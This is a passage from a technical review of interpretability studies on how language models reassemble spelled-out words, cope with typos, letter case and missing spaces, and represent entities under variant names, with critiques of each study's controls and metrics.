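If Yang and colleagues scaled the vectors before applying the formula, this problem disappears.

More seriously, they report no control with random directions. Any change to the residual stream might lower accuracy, so the important comparison is with a change of similar size that leaves the recovered word in place. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced such a control for experiments that remove a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal states. The control removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. If this harms performance at least as much as removing the property, the experiment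 provides no evidence that the model uses the property.

Using random removal as a control can overturn a result. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random removal did more harm than the original targeted method in two of three cases. This did not happen with mean projection or LEACE, two targeted methods that are more precise.

For single words, however, random directions would be a weak control. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts for on average only 1/4,096 of the vector's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. A better control would remove the vector of a similar word that isn't in the question. If removing the `Spain` vector from a question about France did much less harm than removing the `France` vector, that would show the effect is specific to the recovered word.

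In multiple-choice questions such as those in ARC-Easy, if the removed tokens include the answer options or their labels, the intervention might prevent the model from giving the right answer even though it has understood the question. This is most likely in models with tied embeddings, where the same vector represents a token in the input and helps predict it in the output.

### Blocking attention between the letters of a word

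Yang and colleagues also tried to stop the model from combining the letters into a word. For "France", they set the attention scores among its six letters to minus infinity, which gives those connections a weight of zero. The letters could no longer exchange information directly, but each could still receive it from earlier words and pass it to later ones. They applied the same mask to the letters of every canonical token in the text.

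They started the mask at different layers and kept it in place through the last one. Starting in the early layers substantially lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, while starting in later layers had a much smaller effect. Early and late masks interfere with the same kind of connection, so the difference suggests that the model mainly needs to pass information between the letters early on, and depends on these connections much less once it has combined the letters.

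An early mask also covers more layers than a late one, but a late mask does little harm, so most of the damage from an early mask must depend on blocking the early layers. In another experiment, masking only the first five layers lowered the recovery score in every model and dataset, so the later layers evidently didn't make up for the loss completely. The timing is consistent with the layer 1 mechanism that Busigin and Pinter found in Llama-2-7B.

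The mask may be slightly broader than intended. As written, it also stops each letter from attending to itself, so some of the damage could come from changes to how the model processes individual letters. Letting each letter attend to itself would isolate the effect of blocking exchange between letters. Blocking an equal number of early connections between letters of different words would show whether connections within a word matter more.

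To check that the mask doesn't simply break the model, Yang and colleagues spelled out "What is the capital of France?" and blocked attention only among the letters of "France".

| Next token | Probability without the mask | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.9998 | 0.181 |
| Rome | below 0.0001 | 0.169 |
| Berlin | below 0.0001 | 0.117 |
| Madrid | below 0.0001 | 0.066 |
| London | below 0.0001 | 0.029 |

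With the mask, the model still predicted mostly capital cities, though its ten most likely answers also included Toronto and Frankfurt. It apparently still recognized that the question asked for a capital but could no longer reliably identify the country. This is the kind of error to expect if the model identifies the entity and the relation separately, as in the standard account of recall.

The example also separates the effect of the name from that of the rest of the question, which the benchmark scores don't do. The other words were also spelled out, but the model could still assemble them normally. When the letters of "France" couldn't exchange information, recall of the fact became much less certain.

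Even so, Paris remained the most likely answer. Later positions could still attend to each of the six letters, so the model may have assembled some of the name there. It could also have used the letters as clues without forming its usual representation of France. One question about a very familiar country isn't enough to show which explanation is right, or how often this would happen with other names.

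### Long tokens and long names

Recovery depends strongly on the length of the canonical token. In Qwen, the score was 0.86 for tokens of two letters and 0.39 for tokens of five or more. The model has to combine more letters to recover a long token, but short tokens may also be matched more often by chance. A token such as `in` could appear in the lists at many positions in a long prompt, and the main version of the score counts a match at any position.

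The low score for long tokens makes Qwen's accuracy even more puzzling. Words such as "magnet", "planet" and "energy", which all have more than five letters, carry much of the meaning of a science question. If Qwen had failed to recover most words of this length, it would probably have lost more than 2.3 points. It may not need every word to choose between four answers, but the result also strengthens the suspicion that the score underestimates how much Qwen recovers.

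For names, the length of the canonical tokens matters more than the length of the name. "France" may be a single six-letter token, which would put it in the group with low recovery even though the country is very familiar. A rare nine-letter surname may consist of several short tokens that could each be easy to recover, but the model would still have to join them into the surname.

If three short tokens each had a 0.86 chance of recovery and the chances were independent, the model would recover all three only 64% of the time. This figure is only illustrative, because failures within a name are probably related. A model might also recognize the complete name directly from the letters, without first recovering the canonical tokens. Its recovery score would then be low even though it had identified the person.

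The opposite error is also possible, because a model could score 100% for recovering `Michael` and `Jordan` without connecting them to the basketball player. After recovering the tokens, it still has to recall facts about him, just as it would if his name were written normally.

The four benchmarks can't show how often this next step succeeds, because they test general knowledge and common sense rather than facts about named people and places. Their results also don't transfer reliably to questions about names. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, character-level input lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score more on WikidataQA's factual statements than on ARC-Easy. OLMo-2-7B's score fell more on ARC-Easy, where it dropped 49.0 points.

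## Typing errors, letter case and missing spaces inside the model

A typing error changes a word's letters as well as its tokens, so the model has to compensate for both. Jain and colleagues compared typos with re-segmentation, which changes only the tokens, in OLMo-2-7B throughout pretraining. In both cases, the model's internal state in every layer except the last moved closer to its usual state as training went on, but differences always remained.

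Their prompts were programming problems. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of letter case or a missing space on how a model represents a named person or place, so the evidence in this section comes from ordinary words and computer code.

### Displacement from the usual state

For each problem, Jain and colleagues recorded the residual stream h at the last token of the prompt. They did this once for the normal prompt and once for each of S altered versions. The *displacement* at layer ℓ is the difference between an altered version and the normal one:

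$$x_\ell = h_\ell(\text{variant})-h_\ell(\text{canonical})$$

They summarized the displacements in two numbers. Here D is the number of coordinates in the vector, x<sup>(k)</sup> is the displacement of the k-th altered version, and x̄ is the average over all S versions:

$$\text{mean}=\lVert\bar{x}_\ell\rVert,\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{\sum_{k}\lVert x_\ell^{(k)}-\bar{x}_\ell\rVert^2}{S\,(D-1)}$$

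The mean measures how far the altered versions shift the state in a common direction, and the variance measures how much they scatter around that shift. For example, if three versions had the displacements (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), the average would be (1, 0), so the mean would be 1 and the variance 2/3. The first coordinate could be a general signal that the text looks odd, while the second depends on the particular alteration.

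If the model were perfectly invariant, every displacement would be zero, and so would their mean and variance. The mean can also be zero when the model isn't invariant, because displacements in opposite directions cancel out. A variance of zero with a large mean would show that the model treats all the altered versions alike, but differently from the normal text.

To re-segment a prompt, Jain and colleagues gave each token a 50% chance of being split at random. To add typos, they altered tokens at the same rate, replacing one letter in each with a neighbour on the keyboard or doubling it. "Return the even digits" might become "retuen the evwn digits". They altered only the plain-English description of the problem, not the surrounding code.

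The mean and variance both fell substantially during pretraining, for typos and for re-segmentation. The model improved at both even though it encountered many typos in ordinary text but no re-segmented words. A general process for combining letters and word pieces would explain this.

### Scale and position

In the last layer, the mean displacement grew during training, and Jain and colleagues conclude that the final layer accentuates the differences. But the state they call layer 32 differs from layer 31 only by a normalization step, which divides each vector by its overall size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The growth must therefore come from this rescaling.

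This also makes the decline in the other layers harder to interpret. Suppose that early in training the displacement at layer 31 has length 10 and the state has length 100, and that later the lengths are 6 and 30. The displacement has shrunk, but it has doubled relative to the state, so it would look larger after normalization. Growing weights in the normalization step could produce the same pattern, in which case the decline at layer 31 would be genuine. Dividing each displacement by the distance between the states for two different problems would help distinguish these explanations.

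Measuring at the end of a programming prompt also limits what the result can show about individual words. The model is about to write code there, so its state may contain little about any particular word in the description. Two versions of the prompt could produce similar states even if the model had misread one of the words. To study a name, one would have to measure the state at its final token, in the layers where facts become available.

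Another experiment by Jain and colleagues tests more directly whether the model can recognize re-segmented words. They gave OLMo-2-7B a Wikipedia passage with its tokens randomly split, followed by the same passage in canonical tokens, and the prompt stated that the two texts were identical. Without the first copy, the model's average loss on the canonical passage was about 2.5 nats per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of 8% for the right token. With the re-segmented copy, the loss fell to about 0.06 nats, or 94%. The model could translate unusual tokens into normal ones almost perfectly, and this ability also developed during pretraining. However, copying a name this way doesn't require identifying whose name it is, and the experiment didn't include typos.

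On the programming problems, typos harmed the instruction-tuned version of the model less than re-segmentation did. Jain and colleagues suggest that changes to the visible text lead the model to explore more varied solutions. A simpler explanation is that their typos were a milder change, since they didn't alter the code and lengthened the prompts less. The result doesn't show that a wrong letter is easier to handle than a wrong split. When Kaplan and colleagues split single words into pieces, the model recovered far fewer of the misspelled words than of the correctly spelled ones.

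### Neurons that respond to typos

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues searched ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families for the components that handle typos. Each model had to name a word from its dictionary definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". For each model, they kept 5,000 definitions that it answered correctly (1,000 for Llama) and inserted a random letter or digit into the most important token of each definition.

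"Young" might become "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into `you` and `neg`. As a control, they split the correctly spelled word into the same number of tokens, for example `y` and `oung`. This allowed Tsuji and colleagues to score each neuron by its response to the wrong letter beyond its response to the split:

$$\Delta_n=s_n^{\text{typo}}-\max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\,s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

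Here s is the neuron's average activation at the altered word and just before the answer. A neuron with activations of 0.2 for normal text, 0.9 for split words and 1.0 for typos scores only 0.1, because it responds almost as strongly to splitting alone. If its activation for split words were 0.3, it would score 0.7. Tsuji and colleagues called the highest-scoring 0.5% of neurons *typo neurons*.

In Gemma 2, many of these neurons were in the first fifth of the layers, where detokenization takes place. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in the last fifth. All the models also had many in the middle layers, which Tsuji and colleagues associate with working out the intended word from the wider context.

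Tsuji and colleagues then set the typo neurons to zero and, for comparison, did the same to an equal number of random neurons. With every neuron active, accuracy on correctly spelled definitions was 100% because of how they chose the definitions.

| Model | Correct spelling, typo neurons off | Typo, all neurons on | Typo, random neurons off | Typo, typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 84% | 86% | 87% | 73% |
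| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 95% | 94% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73% | 69% | 61% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87% | 90% | 89% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 94% | 93% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84% | 92% | 91% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86% | 92% | 92% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 92% | 95% | 94% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93% | 96% | 96% | 85% |

Removing the typo neurons did more harm than removing random ones, so they matter for the task. But in seven of the ten models, removing them lowered performance on correctly spelled text by at least as many percentage points as on text with typos. The other three, all Qwen models, lost more on text with typos. Tsuji and colleagues accept that the neurons probably also help with grammar and word structure in general, and the results give little reason to think that most models have a separate mechanism for typos.

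A neuron may also respond to a typo because the typo has disrupted it. In the two larger Gemma models, more of the typo neurons were in the early layers when the model answered incorrectly. When Gemma models of any size answered correctly, more were in the early middle layers, about 20% to 40% of the way through the model. The neurons in these early middle layers are better candidates for helping the model recover from the typo.

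The corresponding experiment on attention heads was less informative. Tsuji and colleagues selected the 1.5% of heads whose attention changed most when there was a typo, and found that most of them spread their attention more widely. Gemma 2 27B answered 67% of the misspelled definitions correctly with these heads removed, but only 33% with random heads removed. In every Llama model and the two largest Qwen models, removing either set reduced accuracy to 18% or less even on correctly spelled text, which is too much damage to show which heads deal with typos. Qwen 2.5 3B depended much more on the selected heads than on random ones, but this was true whether or not the text contained a typo.

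### Repairing a word or ignoring it

A model may answer correctly because it has recovered the misspelled word or because it didn't need that word. For example, one altered definition reads "not refined or pbrocessed", and the answer, "unrefined", can almost be worked out from the intact word "refined" alone. Tsuji and colleagues point out that their experiments can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

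A factual question seldom contains any clue to the entity besides its name. If a question asks for the occupation of "Stan Covaleski", a model that ignores the misspelled surname has only "Stan" to identify him. The middle-layer neurons that seem to use context would have little context to use, so the model would have to rely mostly on the letters in the name.

Some evidence suggests that models do rely on the letters. *Word Form Matters* (2025) found that when a word's letters were scrambled, how well models reconstructed its meaning depended more on the word's form than on its context. Specialized attention heads processed the form, and they worked in much the same way however badly the letters were scrambled. The closest evidence on names from inside a model comes from Yona and colleagues, who identified neurons in Qwen2.5-7B tied to particular entities and report that these neurons are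 robust to typos.

### Letter case

A tokenizer that preserves case treats "H" and "h" as different symbols. A merge it learned from "Hawaii" doesn't apply to "hawaii", so the two forms start with different tokens. Words in capitals often have more pieces because they are less common in text and the tokenizer has learned fewer merges for them. In an example from *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025), "triangle" is a single token, but "TRIANGLE" consists of `TRI` and `ANGLE`.

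A model shouldn't ignore letter case entirely, because case can change a word's meaning. "Turkey" is usually the country and "turkey" the bird, so a model that represented them identically would lose that distinction. It could safely treat "Hawaii" and "hawaii" alike, since the lower-case form has no other meaning. A test of letter case would therefore need to separate names whose meaning depends on case from those whose meaning doesn't, or it would count some sensible distinctions as failures.

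In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) measured how letter case affects attention in 13 models, four of which also process images. They put the part of a text that contained the answer in capitals and the rest in lower case. In every text model that doesn't reason at length before answering, attention became more concentrated on the part in capitals. Accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, so more attention to a word doesn't mean the model understands it better.

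These results don't show whether "HAWAII" and "Hawaii" lead to the same entity representation. Attention weights describe how strongly other positions draw on a token, and a model could attend strongly to a name it failed to identify. The capitals also change how the tokenizer splits the words, so the shift in attention may partly come from the new tokens.

### Missing and added spaces

A token such as `_Wars` includes the preceding space, so the vocabulary often contains a second version, `Wars`, with its own input vector. *Lost in Space* (2025) compared such pairs in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found an average cosine similarity of 0.369, against 0.016 for random pairs of tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports a similarity of about 0.6 between the versions of a single letter with and without a space in Llama 3.1, and about 0.2 between different letters.

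The versions of a word with and without a leading space start out related but far from identical, so the layers have to learn to treat them as the same word. Training gives them many chances to learn this for whole names, which often appear without a leading space after a quotation mark or an opening bracket. A missing space inside a name is rarer. In "StarWars", the model may have to reassemble the second word and also identify where it begins.

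The closest measurements come from computer code. Li and colleagues tested nine models on programs after changing the case of variable and function names or adding spaces that don't affect what the program does. In one example, the tokenizer split `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`, and the model translated the program incorrectly. Adding a space after the dot changed the tokens to `.` and `_factorial`, and the model then translated the program correctly.

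Average accuracy across the nine models changed by no more than 2.9 percentage points under any rule, and changing letter case had less effect than the most extensive changes in spacing. Again, many individual results changed in ways the averages don't show. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the most accurate model, switched between a right and a wrong result in 6.09% of the affected cases on average, and in up to 60% under one rule. Li and colleagues traced the problem to the early layers, where the tokens don't match the units of the programming language.

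A model has to recognize a variable name as one unit, just as it does an entity name. But the program usually shows what the variable stands for, whereas a model has to recall facts about Hawaii from its weights. The spacing rules also only add spaces, so they can't be used to test the effect of a missing space.

Re-segmentation could be used to test how missing spaces in names affect recall. A researcher could give the model "Star Wars" as `_Star`, `_`, `W`, `ars` and "StarWars" as `_Star`, `W`, `ars`, so that the two sequences differ only in the token for the space. If both led to the same state at the final name token, the missing space itself would do no harm, and any loss of recall compared with the normal `_Star`, `_Wars` would come from splitting the second word.

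## Whether different mentions of one entity lie close together inside the model

Researchers can compare two names for an entity by measuring how close the model's states are at the final name token. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, did this for nearly 8,000 entities in five models. Most mentions lay closer to the average state for their own entity than to the average for any other, but this held less reliably when an entity's names looked very different.

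### Mentions from Wikipedia

A *mention* is a single occurrence of a name in a text. Sakata and colleagues took their mentions from ZELDA, a dataset of Wikipedia paragraphs that Milich and Akbik (2023) built for programs that match names to entities. Each mention is a link, and the linked page identifies the entity. If one article links "Māori All Blacks" and another links "New Zealand Maori Rugby" to the same page, both are mentions of that team.

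Sakata and colleagues removed entities with fewer than five mentions and sentences longer than 500 tokens. This left 7,877 entities, 24,289 names and 164,516 sentences, or about three names and 21 sentences per entity. Milich and Akbik note that a Wikipedia article usually links only the first mention of an entity. Writers tend to give a fuller name there, so the data probably contain relatively few short forms, such as surnames alone.

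The five models were GPT-2, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The researchers gave each model every sentence twice in a row, as in "Alice went to Paris. Alice went to Paris.", and recorded the residual stream at the final token of the name in the second copy. By then the model has processed the whole sentence once, so the state at "Alice" can reflect the words that follow it.

### Purity and inverse purity

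For each entity e, Sakata and colleagues averaged the states of all its mentions to get a *centroid*. They then assigned every mention to the nearest centroid. Class(e) is the set of mentions that really belong to e, and Cluster(e) is the set assigned to its centroid. Two measures compare these sets:

$$\text{purity}(e)=\frac{\max_{e'}|\text{Cluster}(e)\cap\text{Class}(e')|}{|\text{Cluster}(e)|},\qquad \text{inverse purity}(e)=\frac{|\text{Cluster}(e)\cap\text{Class}(e)|}{|\text{Class}(e)|}$$

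Purity is the share of a cluster that belongs to its most common entity, like precision in a search engine. Inverse purity is the share of an entity's mentions that end up in its own cluster, like recall in a search engine, which is unrelated to factual recall. The F1 score combines purity P and inverse purity I as 2PI/(P + I).

For example, the basketball team Saski Baskonia also appears in texts as Taugrés. Suppose it has ten mentions, six as "Saski Baskonia" and four as "Taugrés", and the four are closer to the centroid of another team, which has 12 mentions of its own. (These numbers are invented.)

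| Entity | Mentions in its cluster | Purity | Inverse purity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saski Baskonia | 6 of its own | 6/6 = 1 | 6/10 = 0.6 | 0.75 |
| The other team | 12 of its own and 4 "Taugrés" | 12/16 = 0.75 | 12/12 = 1 | 0.86 |

The score is calculated over mentions rather than distinct names, so an entity can score well because its most common name is in the right cluster. If "Taugrés" accounted for only one mention in ten, the team's F1 would be 0.95 even with that name in the wrong cluster.

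A perfect score is also possible when the names lead to different states. For example, if the states were points on a line, with the six "Saski Baskonia" mentions at 0 and the four "Taugrés" mentions at 5, their centroid would be at 2. If the next centroid were at 20, all ten mentions would fall into the right cluster, even though the two names would be easy to tell apart. A high score is therefore compatible with either a single shared representation or a partly shared one.

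### The reduction to 20 dimensions

With enough dimensions, even random vectors form nearly perfect clusters. In 4,096 dimensions they scored 0.99, higher than Llama-2-7B's 0.93. This happens because each mention contributes to its own centroid. For random vectors in d dimensions with n mentions per entity, the average squared distances are

$$\text{own centroid: } d\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right),\qquad \text{another centroid: } d\left(1+\tfrac{1}{n}\right)$$

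In thousands of dimensions, chance variation is too small to reverse this difference. Sakata and colleagues therefore reduced the states to 20 dimensions with *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA), which uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. Llama-2-7B still scored 0.91, compared with 0.01 for random 20-dimensional vectors.

FastText, however, scored 0.85 in 20 dimensions, the same as GPT-2. FastText assigns each word a fixed vector, and the researchers averaged the vectors of the words in each name without using the surrounding sentence. Much of the clustering evidently doesn't require a language model, since names such as "Emmy", "Emmys" and "Emmy Awards" already have similar FastText vectors.

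The use of labels also makes it harder to support the claim that information about entities occupies a small subspace. Because the labels group "Taugrés" with "Saski Baskonia", LDA can favor directions in which the two names happen to agree. A linear classifier trained on 80% of the mentions and tested on the rest also scored about 0.9, but most names probably appeared in both sets. Leaving every mention of "Taugrés" out of the fitting would show whether the name falls near "Saski Baskonia" when its label isn't used.

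### Names that look different

To measure how much an entity's names differ, Sakata and colleagues used the *Levenshtein distance* L, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. An entity's *mention variability* D is the average over all pairs of its k names, with each distance divided by the length of the longer name:

$$D=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{L(m_i,m_j)}{\max(|m_i|,|m_j|)}$$

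For "NYC" and "New York City", ten insertions and a longer name of 13 characters give 10/13, or 0.77.

They plotted F1 against D and reported the area under the curve, which is roughly the average F1 with each level of variability weighted equally. This area is unrelated to the AUROC in the canonicity experiments.

| Model | Input vectors | Layer 2 | Best layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
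| GPT-2 | 0.377 | 0.589 | 0.663 (layer 6 of 12) | 0.645 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.290 | 0.695 | 0.818 (layer 7 of 32) | 0.635 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.290 | 0.748 | 0.839 (layer 6 of 40) | 0.655 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.441 | 0.805 | 0.833 (layer 5 of 32) | 0.665 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.305 | 0.780 | 0.826 (layers 4 and 6 of 32) | 0.662 |

FastText scored 0.611 on this measure. Giving each distinct name its own fixed random vector scored 0.413, only because the same string often recurs. At their best layers, the larger models clearly did better than both, so their states contain more than the wording of the name. GPT-2 was only slightly better than FastText.

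In the larger models, the scores peak in the first quarter of the layers. In Llama-2-7B, they peak just after layers 2 to 6, where Busigin and Pinter found that the model puts split words back together. By the last layer, the scores are only a little above FastText's. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word interferes with distinguishing entities in that layer.

Clustering was noticeably worse in every model when D exceeded 0.8. Saski Baskonia is in this range, and Llama-2-7B's F1 for the team was 0.5. An entity would get this score if, for example, its cluster contained only a third of its mentions and nothing else.

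But D measures differences in letters, so it doesn't separate names that share a word from names that don't. "Rangoon" and "Yangon" share no word but differ by only 0.29, while "Ali" and "Muhammad Ali" differ by 0.75. Pairs above 0.8 include both obscure aliases and very familiar ones such as "US" and "United States" (0.85). The decline suggests that clustering is weaker for names that look unrelated, but names without a shared word have no separate score.

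### The influence of the sentence

Mentions of "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés" may also be close together because both names occur in sentences about basketball. The model has processed the whole sentence before it reaches the second copy of the name, so its internal state there could reflect the sentence's topic more than the name.

Sakata and colleagues also found that in Llama-2-7B, mentions of the country Georgia and the US state of Georgia are mixed together at the input but clearly separated by layer 8. Because the name is identical, the difference must come from the rest of the sentence. They conclude that context is essential for grouping an entity's different names.

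None of the baselines removes the name and keeps the sentence. Replacing every name with a meaningless word would show how well mentions cluster from context alone, and placing all the names in the same neutral sentence would show how much the names contribute. Because only the first mention in each article is linked, few of an entity's sentences are likely to come from the same article, which rules out one extreme version of the problem.

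### The link to word prediction

Sakata and colleagues had Llama-2-7B complete "[name] was founded in" and a similar prompt about headquarters, without helpful context. They tested 20 organizations that each have similar names (D up to 0.3) and 20 that each have very different names (D of at least 0.7). For each organization, they calculated the share of its names that produced its most frequent answer. This share averaged 71% in the first group and 39% in the second.

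They take this to support a link between confused representations and inconsistent answers. The evidence is indirect, because they grouped the organizations by how their names were spelled, not by how well their mentions clustered. The second group would also tend to score lower if its organizations had more names, because the share can't fall below 50% with two names but can fall to 20% with five.

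Some of the conflicting answers were close to each other. For example, the model gave 1847 as the founding year of "Holy Cross Brothers" and 1845 for "Brothers of Holy Cross". Both names might lead to one representation with only a rough date, or the model might have learned a separate rough date for each name.

Another experiment copied the state of a mention into the question "Does X refer to A or B?", where the wrong option was a similar entity, such as San Francisco when the right answer was San Diego. With states from early layers, Llama-2-13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was higher for entities with better-separated clusters, but the correlation was weak (0.18). Because many mentions share words with the correct option, the model could sometimes have matched the wording without identifying the entity.

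### Regenerating a name from its final token

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, investigated whether the state at the final name token contains enough information to write out the whole name:

1. The model reads a sentence from CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset with labeled names.
2. The researchers record the state z at the final token of a name, at one layer.
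3. They start a new run whose input consists only of z and a learned *task vector* θ.
4. The model writes a name, which counts as correct only if it matches the original exactly.

They trained a separate task vector for each layer ℓ, choosing the one that made the correct names m most probable:

$$\theta_\ell=\arg\max_{\theta}\sum_m \log p(m\mid z_m^{\ell},\theta)$$

The model's own weights didn't change. A single vector can prompt the model to write a name but has little room to store thousands of names, so the information about each name must come from z and the model's weights.

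The best models, Pythia-6.9B and Microsoft's Phi-2 and Phi-3, regenerated up to 65% of the names. Larger Pythia models generally did better than smaller ones. States from the middle layers, broadly defined, worked best. According to Morand and colleagues, the best layer was 7 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B, 13 of 32 in Pythia-2.8B and 22 of 32 in Phi-2.

For Phi-2, the final token's input vector alone was enough to recover 33% of the names, partly because about 13% of the names have only one token and some final tokens leave few possibilities for the rest of the name. The average of all the name's input vectors was enough for 51%, but the tokens' order was unreliable, so "ITALY" came back as "YALIT". The final token's state in the middle layers was enough for 64%, so the layers do more than collect the tokens.

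Success at regenerating a name depended more on how often it appeared in the Pile, Pythia's training text, than on how many tokens it had. A frequent name with several tokens could be regenerated almost as if it were a single token, while a rare name such as Mandelbrot (`Mand`, `el`, `bro`, `t`) was much harder. All the names were in their canonical tokens, so this result doesn't show that re-segmenting a name is harmless.

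In a control experiment, Phi-2 regenerated only 9% of random three-token sequences. Morand and colleagues take this as evidence of a special mechanism for entities. But random sequences are also much less predictable than names, so a stricter comparison would use common phrases that occur as often as the names.

When the original sentence was also available, Phi-2's success rose from 64% to 93%, because it could copy the name. Morand and colleagues conclude that the final token stores the whole name for many frequent names, but not in general. A single vector has enough space, since they could train an artificial one to produce almost any name of reasonable length. But storing a rare name at its final token adds little when attention can retrieve the earlier tokens.

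The method may still underestimate what the state contains. Applying a learned linear transformation to the state before inserting it improved the results, so some of the missing information was present in a form that the task vector alone couldn't extract.

### Identifying an entity without storing its name

A model's internal state could identify an entity without containing its name. Suppose "NYC" and "New York City" led to exactly the same state. Under Sakata and colleagues' method, this would be ideal clustering. But the model would regenerate the same name in both cases, so at least one answer would be wrong under Morand and colleagues' scoring. Morand and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their score a lower bound.

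The failures they publish for Phi-2 include such cases, among others:

| Name in the text | Name the model wrote | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Rangoon | Yangon | the same city |
| Major | John Major | probably the same person |
| IGLS | GLIS | the letters |
| M. Waugh | J. Waugh | the surname |
| Roberto Mancini | Carlo Mazzone | Italian football |

Only the first two of the 20 randomly chosen failures are clearly other names for the same entity. If that proportion is typical, accepting such answers would raise the score by only about four percentage points.

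Another experiment by Morand and colleagues shows more clearly that the information that helps a model spell a name differs from the information that leads to facts about its bearer. They trained a linear function on 50 examples to turn the state of a landmark, such as the Eiffel Tower, into the state of its country. With states from the final name token, Phi-2 then produced the right country 74% of the time. Averaging the states of all the name's tokens, or applying the linear transformation that had helped before, made names easier to regenerate but countries harder to obtain.

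In one example, Phi-2 produced an entity's usual name from its internal state at an alias. Given "The City of Lights iconic landmark", it regenerated "Paris, the City of Light" from the state at "Lights" in layer 11, and "Paris" in layer 26. The state at "Lights" depends only on "The City of Lights", so the words "iconic landmark" could not have suggested Paris. But this is a single example with a very famous nickname, and the same method returned "City of Lights" in layer 21.

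### Closeness and recall

Even if two names lead to similar states without help from the rest of the sentence, the model may not recall facts through a shared representation. Suppose the model has learned separately that "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés" are Spanish basketball teams. Recalling these facts separately for each name would add information about Spain and basketball to the residual stream in both cases, which would make the two states more similar even without a shared representation.

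It also matters which directions are compared. The representations of two names could agree in the 20 directions that LDA selects but differ in the one from which an attention head reads the founding year. They could also be far apart overall and still agree in that one direction.

An intervention would be a clearer test if it left the model's facts about other entities intact. Individual neurons that respond to several names for one entity are a more precise target than a cluster.

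## Single neurons that respond to an entity under several names

Yona and colleagues searched seven language models for single MLP neurons tied to one entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, the same neuron ranked first for most spellings of "Barack Obama". One neuron ranked first for "FBI" and its full form, and another for "Paris" in several scripts. Changing one neuron's activation could suppress facts about an entity or bring them back. But none of these interventions used questions that referred to the entity by a variant name, so they don't show that the model recalls facts through the same neuron under each name.

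Yona and colleagues call these neurons *entity cells*, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that stands for a person's grandmother. The grandmother cell started as a joke, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025). In a 1969 lecture, the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin described a fictional surgeon who erased a patient's memory of his mother by deleting one cell.

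### The stability score

The search used 200 popular entities from PopQA: 48 people, 82 places, six organizations and 64 others, mainly films and television series. Each name went into prompts of the form "The [attribute] of [entity]", such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". The researchers recorded the activation a of every neuron at the final name token. Some neurons are more active than others on any text, so they compared each activation with the neuron's average μ and standard deviation σ over 399 generic prompts:

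$$z=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad S=\frac{(\text{mean of }z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of }z}$$

The mean and standard deviation in S are taken over the prompts about one entity. (Both formulas also add a millionth to the denominator, to avoid dividing by zero.) The neuron with the highest S is the candidate entity cell. The values of z below are invented:

| Neuron | "The origin of…" | "The role of…" | "The location of…" | Mean | Standard deviation | S |
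|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 64 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 10.7 |
| C | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

Neurons A and B have the same average activation, but A scores higher because it responds about equally to all three prompts. A weakness of the score is that neuron C, which is barely active, scores higher than A because its activation hardly varies.

The formula also doesn't compare a neuron's responses across entities, so a neuron that responded equally to every American president could rank first for Obama. This rarely happened, since the 200 entities have 197 different top neurons.

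It is unclear how many prompts the ranking used. The appendix describes 100 attributes, but according to the stated limitations there were two prompts per entity, which can make individual results unstable. With only two prompts, chance could matter a great deal, because Qwen2.5-7B has nearly 19,000 neurons in each of its 28 layers and some will have almost the same activation on both prompts by accident. For 190 of the 200 entities, the search found the same top neuron in the instruction-tuned version of the model, which is evidence against chance. But that version started from the same weights, so a neuron that ranked first by accident could sometimes do so again.

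### Why the top neurons are in early layers

For 198 of the 200 entities, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words. The early position fits with Sakata and colleagues' finding that mentions of an entity cluster best in early layers, and with Google DeepMind's finding that the lookup for athletes happens in layers 2 to 6.

Yona and colleagues point out that the architecture doesn't force this result, because they ranked the neurons of all layers together. But the score itself may favour early layers. At "Trump" in "The role of Donald Trump", the residual stream starts as the vector for that token alone and only gradually gains information about "role". Activations in early layers should therefore vary less from prompt to prompt, which raises their scores because the score divides by that variation. Ranking the neurons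 by their average activation alone would show how much of the pattern remains.

### Reversing a neuron's activation

To test whether a top neuron affects recall, the researchers multiplied its activation by a factor α, which they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. At α = 0 the neuron contributes nothing, and at α = −3 it adds three times its usual output to the residual stream with the opposite sign.

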